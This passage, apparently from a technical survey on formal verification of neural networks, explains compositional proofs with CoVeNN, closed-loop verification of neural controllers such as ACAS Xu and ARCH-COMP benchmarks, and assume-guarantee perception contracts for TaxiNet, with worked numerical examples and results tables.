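2. For each earlier piece, search for inputs that make its output neurons as low and as high as possible, using gradients. The lowest and highest values found form the sampled range.
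3. For the neurons with the widest ranges, guess new limits between the sampled range and the proven one.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that the piece stays within the guessed limits. If it cannot, loosen them by the amount that it failed to prove.
5. Try the last piece again from the new ranges. If the property remains unproved, return to step 2, for at most four rounds.

The true upper limit of a neuron always lies between the highest sample and the proven limit, because the network really produces the sampled value and can never exceed the proven one. If s is the highest sample, u the proven upper limit and F a factor between 0 and 1, CoVeNN's guess is

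s + F(u − s)

The guess for the lower limit mirrors this one. Setting F to 0 would give the sampled range, which is very likely too narrow, and setting it to 1 would give the range already proven.

Suppose two neurons at the cut have proven ranges of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, and sampled ranges of −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. With F = 0.5, the upper guesses are

2 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 3.5

4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7

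so the guessed ranges are ±3.5 and ±7. The version of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* submitted for review uses the same starting numbers but prints ±3 and ±5, and the Duong and colleagues conference slides repeat this. No single factor gives both values, since ±3 would require F = 1/3 and ±5 would require F = 1/6. The slip affects only the illustration.

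Now suppose the verifier cannot prove that the first neuron, n₁, stays at or below 3.5. The most it can prove is

3.5 − n₁ ≥ −0.5

This is the same as n₁ ≤ 4, which the failed attempt has already proved, so CoVeNN can use it as a limit without another check. If the lower limit needs the same correction and the guess for the second neuron holds, the new ranges are ±4 and ±7. The published example also ends with these ranges, and the verifier uses them to prove the property for the last piece.

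CoVeNN ends up using whatever limit the verifier managed to prove, so the guess probably serves mainly to give branch and bound a definite claim to prove. Branch and bound stops after little improvement if the guess is too generous, and splits cases it can never prove if the guess is too strict.

### Proofs, but no counterexamples

CoVeNN is sound if the verifier it uses is sound, but it is not complete, even if that verifier is. It returns either "holds" or "unknown" for a property. It cannot report a violation in the last piece as a counterexample, because the violation starts from a point in I that the earlier layers may never produce. In the small network, h₁ = h₂ = 2 is such a point.

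This resembles a spurious counterexample in a merged network, which the refinement loop uses to decide which neurons to separate. CoVeNN does not use such points yet, but Duong and colleagues plan to use them to identify which ranges at the cut need tightening. Meanwhile, engineers can search for real counterexamples by running the whole network on selected inputs, which takes far less memory than bounding it.

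### What CoVeNN has proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks, with 20 randomly generated robustness properties for each. Four of the networks are residual image classifiers and three are autoencoders. The autoencoder properties require that when the input changes slightly, no value in the reconstructed picture differs from the original by more than a set amount. Each query had a one-hour limit on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. The table gives the number of properties proved, out of 20 per network.

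| Network | Layers | Parameters | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without tightening | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
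| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 230,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 348,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 706,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| All | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 59 | 95 |

The published abstract gives the same numbers of networks and properties, and the slides by Duong and colleagues repeat the totals of 14, 45 and 95. Other settings of CoVeNN proved three more properties. No tool proved the remaining 42 or found a counterexample to them, so any of them could be true or false.

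The benefit comes almost entirely from networks that do not fit in memory. In a separate test with ten properties per network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both handled residual networks of up to nine blocks but ran out of GPU memory on every property for networks of 12 or more blocks. Running them on a CPU with 128 GB of memory did not help, because either the operating system stopped them or a single pass of bound propagation took more than half an hour.

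Duong and colleagues chose networks that were too difficult for existing verifiers, so the ratio of 95 to 14 would be much smaller on a more typical set. CoVeNN made no cuts to the six-block network and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT alone, so that result cannot show how many proofs are lost by cutting. Measuring the loss would require cutting networks that a verifier can also handle whole and comparing the two results.

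Tightening raised the number of proofs from 3 to 44 on the three autoencoders and from 9 to 18 on the 18-block classifier. It made no difference on the largest classifier, where the initial boxes were already small enough for all 13 proofs once the network was divided into three pieces that fit in memory. On the deep autoencoder, CoVeNN was still tightening ranges for 15 of the 20 properties when the one-hour limit expired.

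CoVeNN proved 95 properties when it tightened 128 neurons per round, but only 83 with 64, because it improved too few ranges. With 256 it proved 91 or 92, because checking so many guesses used up the time. Changing F from 1/3 to 1/2 changed the total by at most one property. The developers compared these settings on the same 140 properties, so 95 is a slightly optimistic estimate for new properties. Even the worst setting proved nearly six times as many properties as NeuralSAT alone.

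Most of the gap between the two versions of CoVeNN comes from the autoencoders. α,β-CROWN lacks several optimisations for transposed convolutions, the layers that expand the compressed code back into an image. Duong and colleagues also did not tune its many settings as its developers would for a competition. On the residual networks, where they could reuse existing settings, the two versions differ by only two properties in total.

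Duong and colleagues describe the largest network as having 110 convolutional layers, but their own list of layers shows that one of the 110 is fully connected. A third of the convolutional layers are on shortcuts, so the longest path from input to output goes through 74 layers. All the networks, including this one, have fewer than a million parameters because their filters have at most 32 channels. ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 16 blocks, has about 25 million.

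The verifier still has to bound more than a million neurons in the largest network. But the results do not show whether the method would work on wider networks, where more values would cross each cut and the box would lose more relations between them.

### Using neuron signs as the condition at the cut

The condition at the cut can also be a pattern that states which neurons in a layer are on (positive) and which are off (zero), instead of a set of ranges. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) used the same rule with such a pattern in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, later known as Prophecy, first proves that the pattern implies the required output, and then that every input in A produces the pattern.

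In the small network, "h₂ is off" is such a pattern. It implies o = h₁, so o ≤ 2, and this bound is exact. But h₂ is off only when x₁ ≤ x₂, which covers half of the input square, so the other half needs a separate proof.

To find useful patterns, Gopinath and colleagues ran 384,221 inputs through one of the ACAS Xu networks and recorded which neurons were on. They then trained decision trees, which predict the advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the neurons. Each path through a tree gives a candidate pattern. Data alone cannot prove that a pattern always leads to the same advisory, so they checked candidates with the verifier Reluplex. When a check failed, they added more neurons to the pattern and tried again.

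One property requires the network to give the advisory "clear of conflict" for a range of encounters with a distant intruder. Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove it directly. Splitting the proof at a pattern in the fifth hidden layer reduced the time to 7 minutes, with 5 spent showing that the pattern implies the advisory and 2 showing that all the allowed inputs produce the pattern. Learning candidate patterns for all the layers took another 4.5 minutes.

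The pattern had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons for the proof to succeed. The method therefore relied on almost every neuron in that layer keeping the same sign over the whole input region. For two properties with larger regions, no single pattern was enough. The best pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618 sample inputs for one property and 256 of 441 for the other. Gopinath and colleagues split these proofs further, running a separate check in parallel for each combination of signs that the covered samples produced in the layers up to the fifth.

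A box can include combinations of neuron values that no network input can produce. Gopinath and colleagues avoid this by requiring the output to be correct for every input that produces the pattern. Checking this condition still involves the whole network, whereas CoVeNN can set the earlier layers aside once it has the box. CoVeNN also needs no training data. It works with activation functions other than ReLU because a box needs only a range for each neuron, while a pattern needs neurons that can be off.

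### Reusing proofs about the later layers

The proof of ⟨I, N₂, G⟩ does not use A, so it holds for every input set that N₁ maps into I. An engineer with many queries about one network may be able to reuse it.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to do this with templates. A template is a box at some layer from which the verifier has already proved the required output. For a new query, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer and checks, with only two comparisons per neuron, whether they lie entirely inside the template. If they do, the query is proved. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

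Reuse can save only a limited amount of time, because every query still has to pass through the earlier layers. If the later layers account for 40% of the time and half of the queries fall inside a template, reuse saves at most 20%, minus the time spent creating the templates. Templates also don't help with queries that are too hard to prove.

A cut can also reduce the number of neurons an exact solver has to handle. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes verification for Ising machines, special hardware that searches for good combinations of yes-or-no variables. These machines can hold only a limited number of variables, and each undecided ReLU needs at least one. The paper proposes bounding the earlier layers with intervals or CROWN on an ordinary computer and giving the machine only the later ones.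 Its digit classifier has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, so a cut between them would reduce the maximum from 96 variables to 32. As with CoVeNN, the result is sound but no longer complete.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) has a different aim. It examines whether a network's decision boundaries, where its output changes from one class to another, stay in the same places after decomposition. It checks robustness near those boundaries but does not try to certify every input in a region, so a successful decomposition of this kind is not a proof about the original network.

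Until recently, a developer who wanted to verify the pieces separately had to write a network file for each one. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the standard format for properties, lets developers name a layer inside a network and set conditions on its values, so they can state the claim ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ about the original file. This makes intermediate conditions easier to exchange between tools, but it saves memory only if the verifier also loads the pieces separately.

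## Verifying a neural-network controller together with the machine it controls

In a closed loop, each command changes the network's next input, so errors can feed back through the machine. The machine can therefore go out of control even if every individual run of the network satisfies the property required of it.

Suppose a controller should bring a machine's single state x to zero. Each step adds a command u, so the next state is x' = x + u. A natural requirement for the network is that u always pushes x back towards zero. The controllers u = −0.5x and u = −2.5x both satisfy it. The first halves x at every step, but the second makes the next state −1.5x, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude by half each time. Checking only the command's direction can't distinguish the two controllers, because they differ in how far the machine moves in response.

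### Collisions despite proved properties

The same problem arises in ACAS Xu, a realistic system. Researchers had checked for years that its networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. This does not prove that the aircraft miss each other, because the turn may be too slow or the networks may issue a different advisory a second later. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with a model of the two aircraft.

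Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are exact, the aircraft using the system follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. It is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

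Bak and Tran avoid bounding the networks by rounding positions, headings and speeds to a grid before a network reads them. The advisory is then the same everywhere in a grid cell, and running the network once per cell is enough to find it. The method works for a network of any size or type, but only with few inputs, because the number of cells multiplies with each one. To limit the number of cells, they search backwards from the collisions:

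1. Divide all collision states into small regions, and pair each region with each advisory that could have applied during the last second.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed advisory the motion is linear, so it can run backwards without any loss of precision.
3. List the grid cells that this earlier set touches and run the network on each. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so try all five possibilities. Keep only the cells where the network really issues the assumed advisory.
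4. If one of these cells lies beyond 60,760 feet, a complete path leads from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second from the cells that remain.

If every branch of the search runs out of earlier states, the system with rounding is safe. Bak and Tran started with a coarse grid, which gave 1,267,200 regions to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed the starting points without rounding, the aircraft also collided under the original networks.

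In one encounter, a slow aircraft cannot turn out of the way of a fast intruder in time. In a second, more worrying encounter, the own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles represent the same direction but are very different inputs to a network, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

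Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each. There were about 17 collisions per batch on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only about one in every 14 batches when altitude changed. The own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

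The method did prove safety when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million regions and took 32 minutes. It applies to the networks with the rounding step, so an engineer relying on it would have to install that step too. The analysis also checks the separation only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, close 2,000 feet in that time, twice the width of the danger zone, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the starting regions, a standard technique, could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

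### Following a set of states forwards

Most tools work forwards from the start. They compute the reachable set, which contains all states the system can get into from the given starting states, one time step after another:

1. Take the set of possible states.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for those states.
3. Bound where the machine can be after one time step.
4. Check the result against the requirement, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

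Each computed set is an over-approximation. If no set contains a forbidden state, the machine never reaches a forbidden state within the computed time. If a set does contain one, the violation may be real or may come from the approximation.

The second step is ordinary bound propagation, but the third can lose far more precision. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller is u = −0.5x, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the next state is x + u, a tool that treats x and u as independent computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for it. The value 1.5 requires x = 1 and u = 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 when x = 1. The true next state is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

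A real network would not compute −0.5x exactly, but a method like CROWN can enclose its output between two lines, for example

−0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1

Adding x to all three parts puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, and therefore between −0.6 and 0.6. If the lines stay the same, the limits develop as follows:

| Steps | x and u independent | Dependence kept, error 0.1 | Truth for u = −0.5x |
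|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±2.25 | ±0.4 | ±0.25 |
| 3 | ±3.4 | ±0.3 | ±0.125 |
| 10 | ±58 | ±0.2 | ±0.001 |

If the analysis treats the ranges as independent, the computed set grows rapidly even though the controller works well. Keeping the dependence makes the error level off at 0.2, because each step halves the error carried over from earlier steps.

When a machine has several state variables, a tool that stores only a box after each step also loses the relationships between them. Suppose the set is a square and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

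Tools therefore use shapes that keep more of these relations. Some use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes with curved sides. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead extends the methods for single networks to the whole loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, combines a copy of the network and the machine's equations for each time step into one large calculation. It encloses the curved parts of the equations between flat surfaces, as CROWN encloses ReLU between lines, and expresses the limits in terms of the starting state. If the limits are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem on a neuron or on a state variable at some intermediate time.

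By default, CLIPPER stores a box after each step and bounds several steps jointly only where the check fails. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition for such systems, after converting them to discrete time steps. Of the eight requirements that hold after the conversion, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. No tool could prove the other two, which concern a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on a cruise controller, compared with 60 for CORA, but 79 seconds on a unicycle model, compared with 13. The unicycle's motion rotates the set of states, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect that their boxes lose too much precision there.

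### Proofs for unlimited time

Forward reachability covers only the steps that the tool computes. A proof for unlimited time needs an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- No step of the system leaves it.
- It contains no unsafe state.

In the example with an error of 0.1, the numbers from −1 to 1 form such a set. If x is anywhere in this set, its next value lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so calculating one step is enough to prove that x never leaves the set.

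The second condition is usually the hardest to check, because it involves the network and the machine at once. General logic solvers can handle the machine's equations but not a large network. Network verifiers have the opposite weakness, since many of them cannot express the machine's motion, especially if it is partly random. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, separate the two with an intermediate condition called a bridge:

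- If the state is in the invariant and the network computes the command, then the state and the command satisfy the bridge.
- If the state and the command satisfy the bridge and the machine moves, then the next state is in the invariant.

CoVeNN uses the same rule to split a network between layers, but here the split is between the network and the machine. A network verifier checks the first claim, and a logic solver checks the second.

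A bridge that limits only the command is often too weak. For u = −0.5x, the condition "u lies between −0.5 and 0.5" still allows x = 1 and u = 0.5, which leads out of the set. Splitting the set at zero solves this:

| State x | Command u | Next state x + u |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 1 |

Both ranges for the next state lie between −1 and 1. The bridge is the statement that x and u match one of the two rows.

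Zhou and Tripakis build such tables automatically. Their program starts with the whole set and uses the bounding engine of α,β-CROWN to compute a range for the commands. The logic solver Z3 then checks whether the machine stays in the set for every state and command in those ranges. If the machine might leave the set, the program halves the range of every state variable and repeats the process on each piece. It stops early if it finds a piece from which every step leaves the set, because the set is then not an invariant.

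They tested the method on an object that moves in a plane and must stay within a rectangle. The network reads the two coordinates and outputs a movement in each direction. The table compares the bridge with checking the whole condition in Z3, with a one-hour limit.

| Neurons in each of the two layers | Z3 alone | With a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
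| 64 | timeout | 0.8 s |
| 512 | timeout | 3.0 s |
| 1,024 | timeout | 1.9 s |

In a second series, the object moved by an unpredictable 50% to 100% of the commanded distance. The bridge method still took at most 5.2 seconds. For one network with 128 neurons per layer, it showed in 2.2 seconds that the proposed set was not an invariant. A different set might still prove that the object stays inside the safe rectangle.

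Someone has to propose the set, and the program only checks it. With two state variables this was easy, because a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe one was enough. With more state variables, finding a set is harder and splitting takes more computation. Halving every range gives four pieces for two variables but 4,096 for 12. The bridge is also not clearly faster than forward reachability, since Zhou and Tripakis report that NNV analyzed the largest of these networks over 50 steps in a few seconds. The bridge's advantage is that its result has no time limit.

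### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Engineers can also prove long-term behaviour with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. If such a function exists, the system settles at the target. For u = −0.5x, the function V(x) = x² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. If the command can be off by 0.1, V is guaranteed to fall only when x is more than 0.2 away from zero. The proof then shows that x approaches the range from −0.2 to 0.2, but not that it reaches zero.

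A barrier certificate concerns safety only. It is a function that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step of the system can raise it from zero or below to a positive value. The states where it is zero or negative therefore form an inductive invariant. Developers can train a network to serve as either kind of certificate, but they still have to prove that the network meets the conditions.

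Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how a network verifier can do this. For a Lyapunov function, they combine the controller, the machine's equations and V into one function

F(x) = V(x) − V(next state)

and have α,β-CROWN prove by branch and bound that F is positive over a box of states.

The proof needs a region that the system cannot leave, such as all states where V is at most some number ρ. Proving that V falls throughout a box is not enough, because the system might leave the box before V has fallen far. The region is usually curved, but the verifier accepts only boxes. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the surrounding box would often be too strict, since a good certificate may fail in a corner outside the region. Li and colleagues therefore require that, for every x in the box, either V(x) is greater than ρ or V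 falls. A full proof must also show that a step from inside the region cannot jump out of the box. V cannot fall any further at the target itself, so Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance, and the check alone does not establish what happens very close to the target.

α,β-CROWN found 68 stability proofs of this kind for the drone controller in the 2026 network-verification competition. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on training such certificates, calls verification the main challenge and proposes tighter bounds based on limits on how sharply the network can curve.

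Another approach is to train the controller to be easier to verify. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which any two runs of the system move closer together. The training uses bound propagation, so it favours controllers for which the proof succeeds.

### What tools could prove in 2026

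Each year, the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems compares tools for closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 systems. CROWN-Reach combines the bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the machine. The table lists each system's number of state variables and the size of its network, given as hidden layers times neurons per layer.

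| System | State variables | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | All four tools proved it |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), three controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of them | Three tools proved all three, immrax two |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | Three tools proved it in 7 to 11 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 and the last advisory | nine of 5 × 20 | Safe or unsafe depending on the start and the pilot |
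| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | Three tools proved it, immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | not stated | Two tools proved one, three found a violation for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | not stated | Three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | Three tools proved it in 3 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
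| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Unsolved |
| Navigating robot, two controllers | 4 | 2 × 64 | All tools proved one, two tools the other |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | not stated | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |

The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them much smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. In a closed loop, the tool has to bound the network's output at every control step and carry the error in those bounds forward to the next step. The machine's own equations add further error.

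The balanced pole's controller, for example, acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to follow 500 control steps to cover the ten seconds of the requirement. During the last two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA could prove this only with each starting range cut to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting set. Similarly, JuliaReach succeeded on the quadrotor only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower in six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

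No tool has solved the docking problem, in which the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer to its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the set. But the starting conditions also leave little margin. The fastest allowed start has a speed of about 0.396, while the limit at the nearest starting position is about 0.403, so an over-approximation of 2% makes the proof fail at the first step. JuliaReach did succeed when it halved the range of starting speeds, which fits this explanation.

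How a network is trained can matter more for verification than its size. The navigating robot's two controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the point-trained one in 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 25 pieces for the set-trained controller and 640 for the point-trained one.

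The set of solved problems has barely changed since *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on the same systems. The clearest progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

Results also depend on how everything outside the network is modeled. In the vertical collision-avoidance problem, the pilot can choose how strongly to follow an advisory. If the aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, it is safe when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not when the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together. At 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under both rules. These proofs do not cover a pilot who varies the choice from one second to the next.

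The model of time can also reverse a result. In most of the competition, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, and the single pendulum then violates a requirement that the three other tools proved. In the step-by-step version that Akinwande and colleagues used, sampled runs indicate that the pendulum requirement fails, as do two of the TORA requirements that all four tools had proved. These results are consistent because they concern different systems, but only a model that matches the real controller's timing can support a claim about the machine. All of these controllers also read the machine's state directly, so the proofs do not carry over to systems such as TaxiNet that must estimate it from camera images.

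## Replacing the camera and the perception network with a contract

The contract for TaxiNet divides the system into M₁, the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂, the camera and the perception network. If M₁ ∥ M₂ stands for the two parts running together, the rule for combining their contracts is

from ⟨A, M₁, G⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, G⟩

The guarantee G sets the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, and the assumption A restricts the estimates. Conventional tools can check the contract for M₁, which contains no neural network, but nobody can list all the images the camera in M₂ might produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore leave the camera and the network out of the proof and work out which estimates would keep the aircraft safe.

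In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed first proving what they could about the network, then using the result in a proof about a braking system that must stop a car within three seconds of a red light. The later work starts from the requirement instead and derives A from M₁ alone.

### A contract worked out by hand

A vehicle with a single state variable is enough to show how this works. Let e be its sideways offset from the centreline in metres, and ê the network's estimate of e. At each step the controller steers back by half the estimated offset, and wind or an uneven surface adds an unknown push w of at most 0.3 m:

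e′ = e − 0.5ê + w, with |w| ≤ 0.3

The vehicle must stay within 2 m of the centreline. If d is the estimation error, so that ê = e + d, then

e′ = 0.5e − 0.5d + w

Suppose the error never exceeds δ. From any offset within 2 m, the next offset is then at most

0.5 × 2 + 0.5δ + 0.3

and this is no more than 2 if δ ≤ 1.4. The range from −2 to 2 is therefore an inductive invariant, and the vehicle never leaves it if it starts there. The assumption A is that the estimate is within 1.4 m of the truth whenever the vehicle is within 2 m of the centreline. An error of 1.5 m would be too much. With a true offset of 2 m, an estimate of 0.5 m and a push of 0.3 m, the next offset is 2 − 0.25 + 0.3 = 2.05 m.

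This contract is stricter than it needs to be, because it sets the same limit everywhere and in both directions. The vehicle stays within 2 m, whatever the push, exactly when e − 0.5ê lies between −1.7 and 1.7. Solving for ê gives

2e − 3.4 ≤ ê ≤ 2e + 3.4

| True offset e | Estimates within 1.4 m of the truth | All estimates that keep the vehicle safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.4 to 1.4 | −3.4 to 3.4 |
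| 1 m | −0.4 to 2.4 | −1.4 to 5.4 |
| 2 m | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.6 to 7.4 |

The last column gives the weakest assumption, which accepts every estimate compatible with the requirement. At an offset of 2 m, the network may overestimate by up to 5.4 m, because this only makes the vehicle steer back harder, but it may underestimate by only 1.4 m. A network that estimates 5 m when the offset is 1 m would do badly in an accuracy test, but that error does not endanger this requirement.

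### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption for TaxiNet automatically. They model M₁ as a finite set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an estimate, a command or a new true position. The coarsest version divides the taxiway into left, centre and right thirds, and the heading into left, straight and right. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right.

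They first check M₁ with perfect estimates, which would expose any fault in the controller itself, and find none. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Add an error state to the model, and send every violation of the requirement there. Hide all labels except true positions and estimates.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a state can lead to the error through the aircraft's own motion, before another estimate arrives, treat it as an error too. Afterwards only an estimate can lead directly to the error.
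3. Merge the states that the same sequence of labels can lead to. If one of them is the error state, treat the merged state as an error.
4. Send all sequences that M₁ can never produce to a harmless extra state, since there is no need to forbid them.
5. Delete the error state. The remaining sequences are the assumption.

If the assumption covers both true positions and estimates, it is exact, meaning that the system is safe if and only if M₂ satisfies it. *Pacti* (2023) describes a more general tool with a similar operation, the quotient. This operation takes a safety contract for a whole vehicle and a contract for its controller, and derives the specification that the object-detection module has to meet.

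For the coarse TaxiNet model, the assumption works out as follows. There are nine possible estimates, three positions times three headings.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Accepted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | all | 9 |
| Centre, heading left or right | all except turning further the same way | 6 |
| Left or right third, straight | all except turning towards the nearer edge | 6 |
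| Right third heading right, or left third heading left | only turning back | 3 |

Suppose the aircraft is in the right third and heading straight. An estimate of "left third, heading right" gets both position and heading wrong, but the controller responds by going straight, so the assumption accepts it. If the aircraft is in the right third and heading right, it leaves the taxiway unless it turns left at once, and only three estimates produce that command. Păsăreanu and colleagues translate such cases back into metres and degrees, and their industrial partner uses the results to help write requirements for the network.

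The computation took 0.08 seconds on a laptop for this version, which has three positions and 99 states in M₁. With 51 positions it took 3 seconds. With 101 positions, each about half as wide, it took 82 seconds, and M₁ had 92,709 states. All versions used three headings. Dividing the heading more finely, or adding a third variable such as speed, would multiply the states again, and Păsăreanu and colleagues expect to need further abstraction for larger systems.

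### An assumption about the estimates alone

An aircraft's true position is not available during operation, so the network estimates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates, so that a monitor can check the assumption during a run. This assumption has 7 states for the coarse model and 301 for the finest.

These numbers depend on which combinations of position and heading the aircraft can reach. The coarse model has nine combinations, but the aircraft can never be heading left in the right third or heading right in the left third, which leaves seven. The finest model has 303 combinations, and all but two are reachable. The starting position is known, the estimates determine the commands, and every command has exactly one effect, so the monitor can track the aircraft's true position without observing it.

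A real aircraft does not move so exactly. In the hand-worked vehicle example, an unknown push adds 0.3 m of uncertainty in each direction at every step. If the vehicle starts at exactly 0, its position is uncertain by 1.8 m in each direction after six steps and by 2.1 m after seven. The possible positions then span 4.2 m, more than the 4 m available, so no sequence of estimates could guarantee safety, and the assumption rules out every run longer than six steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption over fewer labels is more restrictive and can accept nothing. Their compact monitor therefore depends on a motion model without disturbances.

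They also checked the assumption against two versions of the real network, one more accurate than the other. They tested each on 11,108 images from the industrial partner to measure how often it confuses one position or heading with another. The probability that the estimates break the assumption approached 1 as the run got longer, although more slowly for the more accurate version. Neither version can therefore satisfy the second premise of the rule as it stands. The model of the complete system met both requirements only with the monitor, which aborts the run as soon as the estimates break the assumption.

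### Learning an error region from data

Păsăreanu and colleagues call it "infeasible" to check formally whether the network meets the contract, but engineers can still test the network. They take pictures with known true positions, run the network on them, and count an estimate as correct if it satisfies the contract. The result applies only to those pictures.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed this idea into perception contracts. A perception contract is a function M that gives a set of possible estimates for each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions on an invariant R:

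- Conformance: for every state in R and every environment in a chosen range, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R.

Large sets make conformance easy and correctness hard, and small sets do the opposite. The group has built M from both ends.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) start with the safety requirement and work out which estimates satisfy it. They run the network on simulated pictures and fit a linear function to its estimates in each part of the state space. The function gives the centre of a set of estimates, and they compute the largest set around this centre that keeps the system safe. Suppose the network in the hand-worked example tends to read 10% low, so that the centre is 0.9e. At e = 2 the centre is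 1.8, and safety requires an estimate between 0.6 and 7.4, so the set can extend 1.2 m in either direction, from 0.6 to 3.0. At e = 0 it can extend 3.4 m. The program checker CBMC confirms that the controller's code is safe with any estimate from these sets.

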